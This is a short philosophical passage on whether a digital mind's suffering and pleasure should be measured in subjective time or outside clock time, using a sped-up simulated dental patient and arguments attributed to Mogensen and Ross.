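If the badness of suffering depends on how long it lasts in outside time, a computer operator could make a digital mind's suffering less bad by speeding up the computer. Suppose a simulated patient has an hour of dental pain. At 1,000 times the speed, that hour takes 3.6 seconds of outside time. The patient has the same thoughts and feelings in the same order and can't tell the difference. Most people who hear about such cases think the pain is equally bad at either speed, and this is probably the best argument for measuring suffering in subjective time.

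Mogensen denies that experiences must be equally bad if the person having them can't tell them apart. If one steady pain lasts one second and another lasts two, we can pair each moment of the shorter pain with the moment twice as far into the longer one, and every pair will feel the same. By one plausible definition, the two pains are then indistinguishable, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

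This argument works for a steady pain with nothing else going on. It is less convincing for the dental patient, who is also thinking, hoping for the end and counting the ceiling tiles. In the slow version, everything about her visit takes longer, but she counts the same number of tiles. The dispute is about whether the extra time matters.

A reader of Mogensen's summary objected that slowing a computer's clock lengthens the pauses between steps without slowing the signals themselves. If the patient feels nothing during the pauses, lengthening them adds no pain. We could then measure her pain in outside time, leave out the pauses, and get the same total at any clock speed. The two views would give the same answer for her, but perhaps not for a mind in which every process ran slower.

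The choice between the views also matters less for some goods than for others. Pleasure and pain last for a certain time, so we have to decide whether to measure that time by the clock or by how long it feels. But if a fast mind comes to understand chemistry in an afternoon, Ross could count that knowledge in its favour without settling how long the afternoon felt.

Speed adds no value of its own, whether subjective time or outside time is what counts. Suppose that a mind has 80 years of experience, all of it pleasant, in 29 outside days. Its pleasure is worth as much as 80 years of the same pleasure at human speed if subjective time counts, and as much as 29 days of it if outside time counts.
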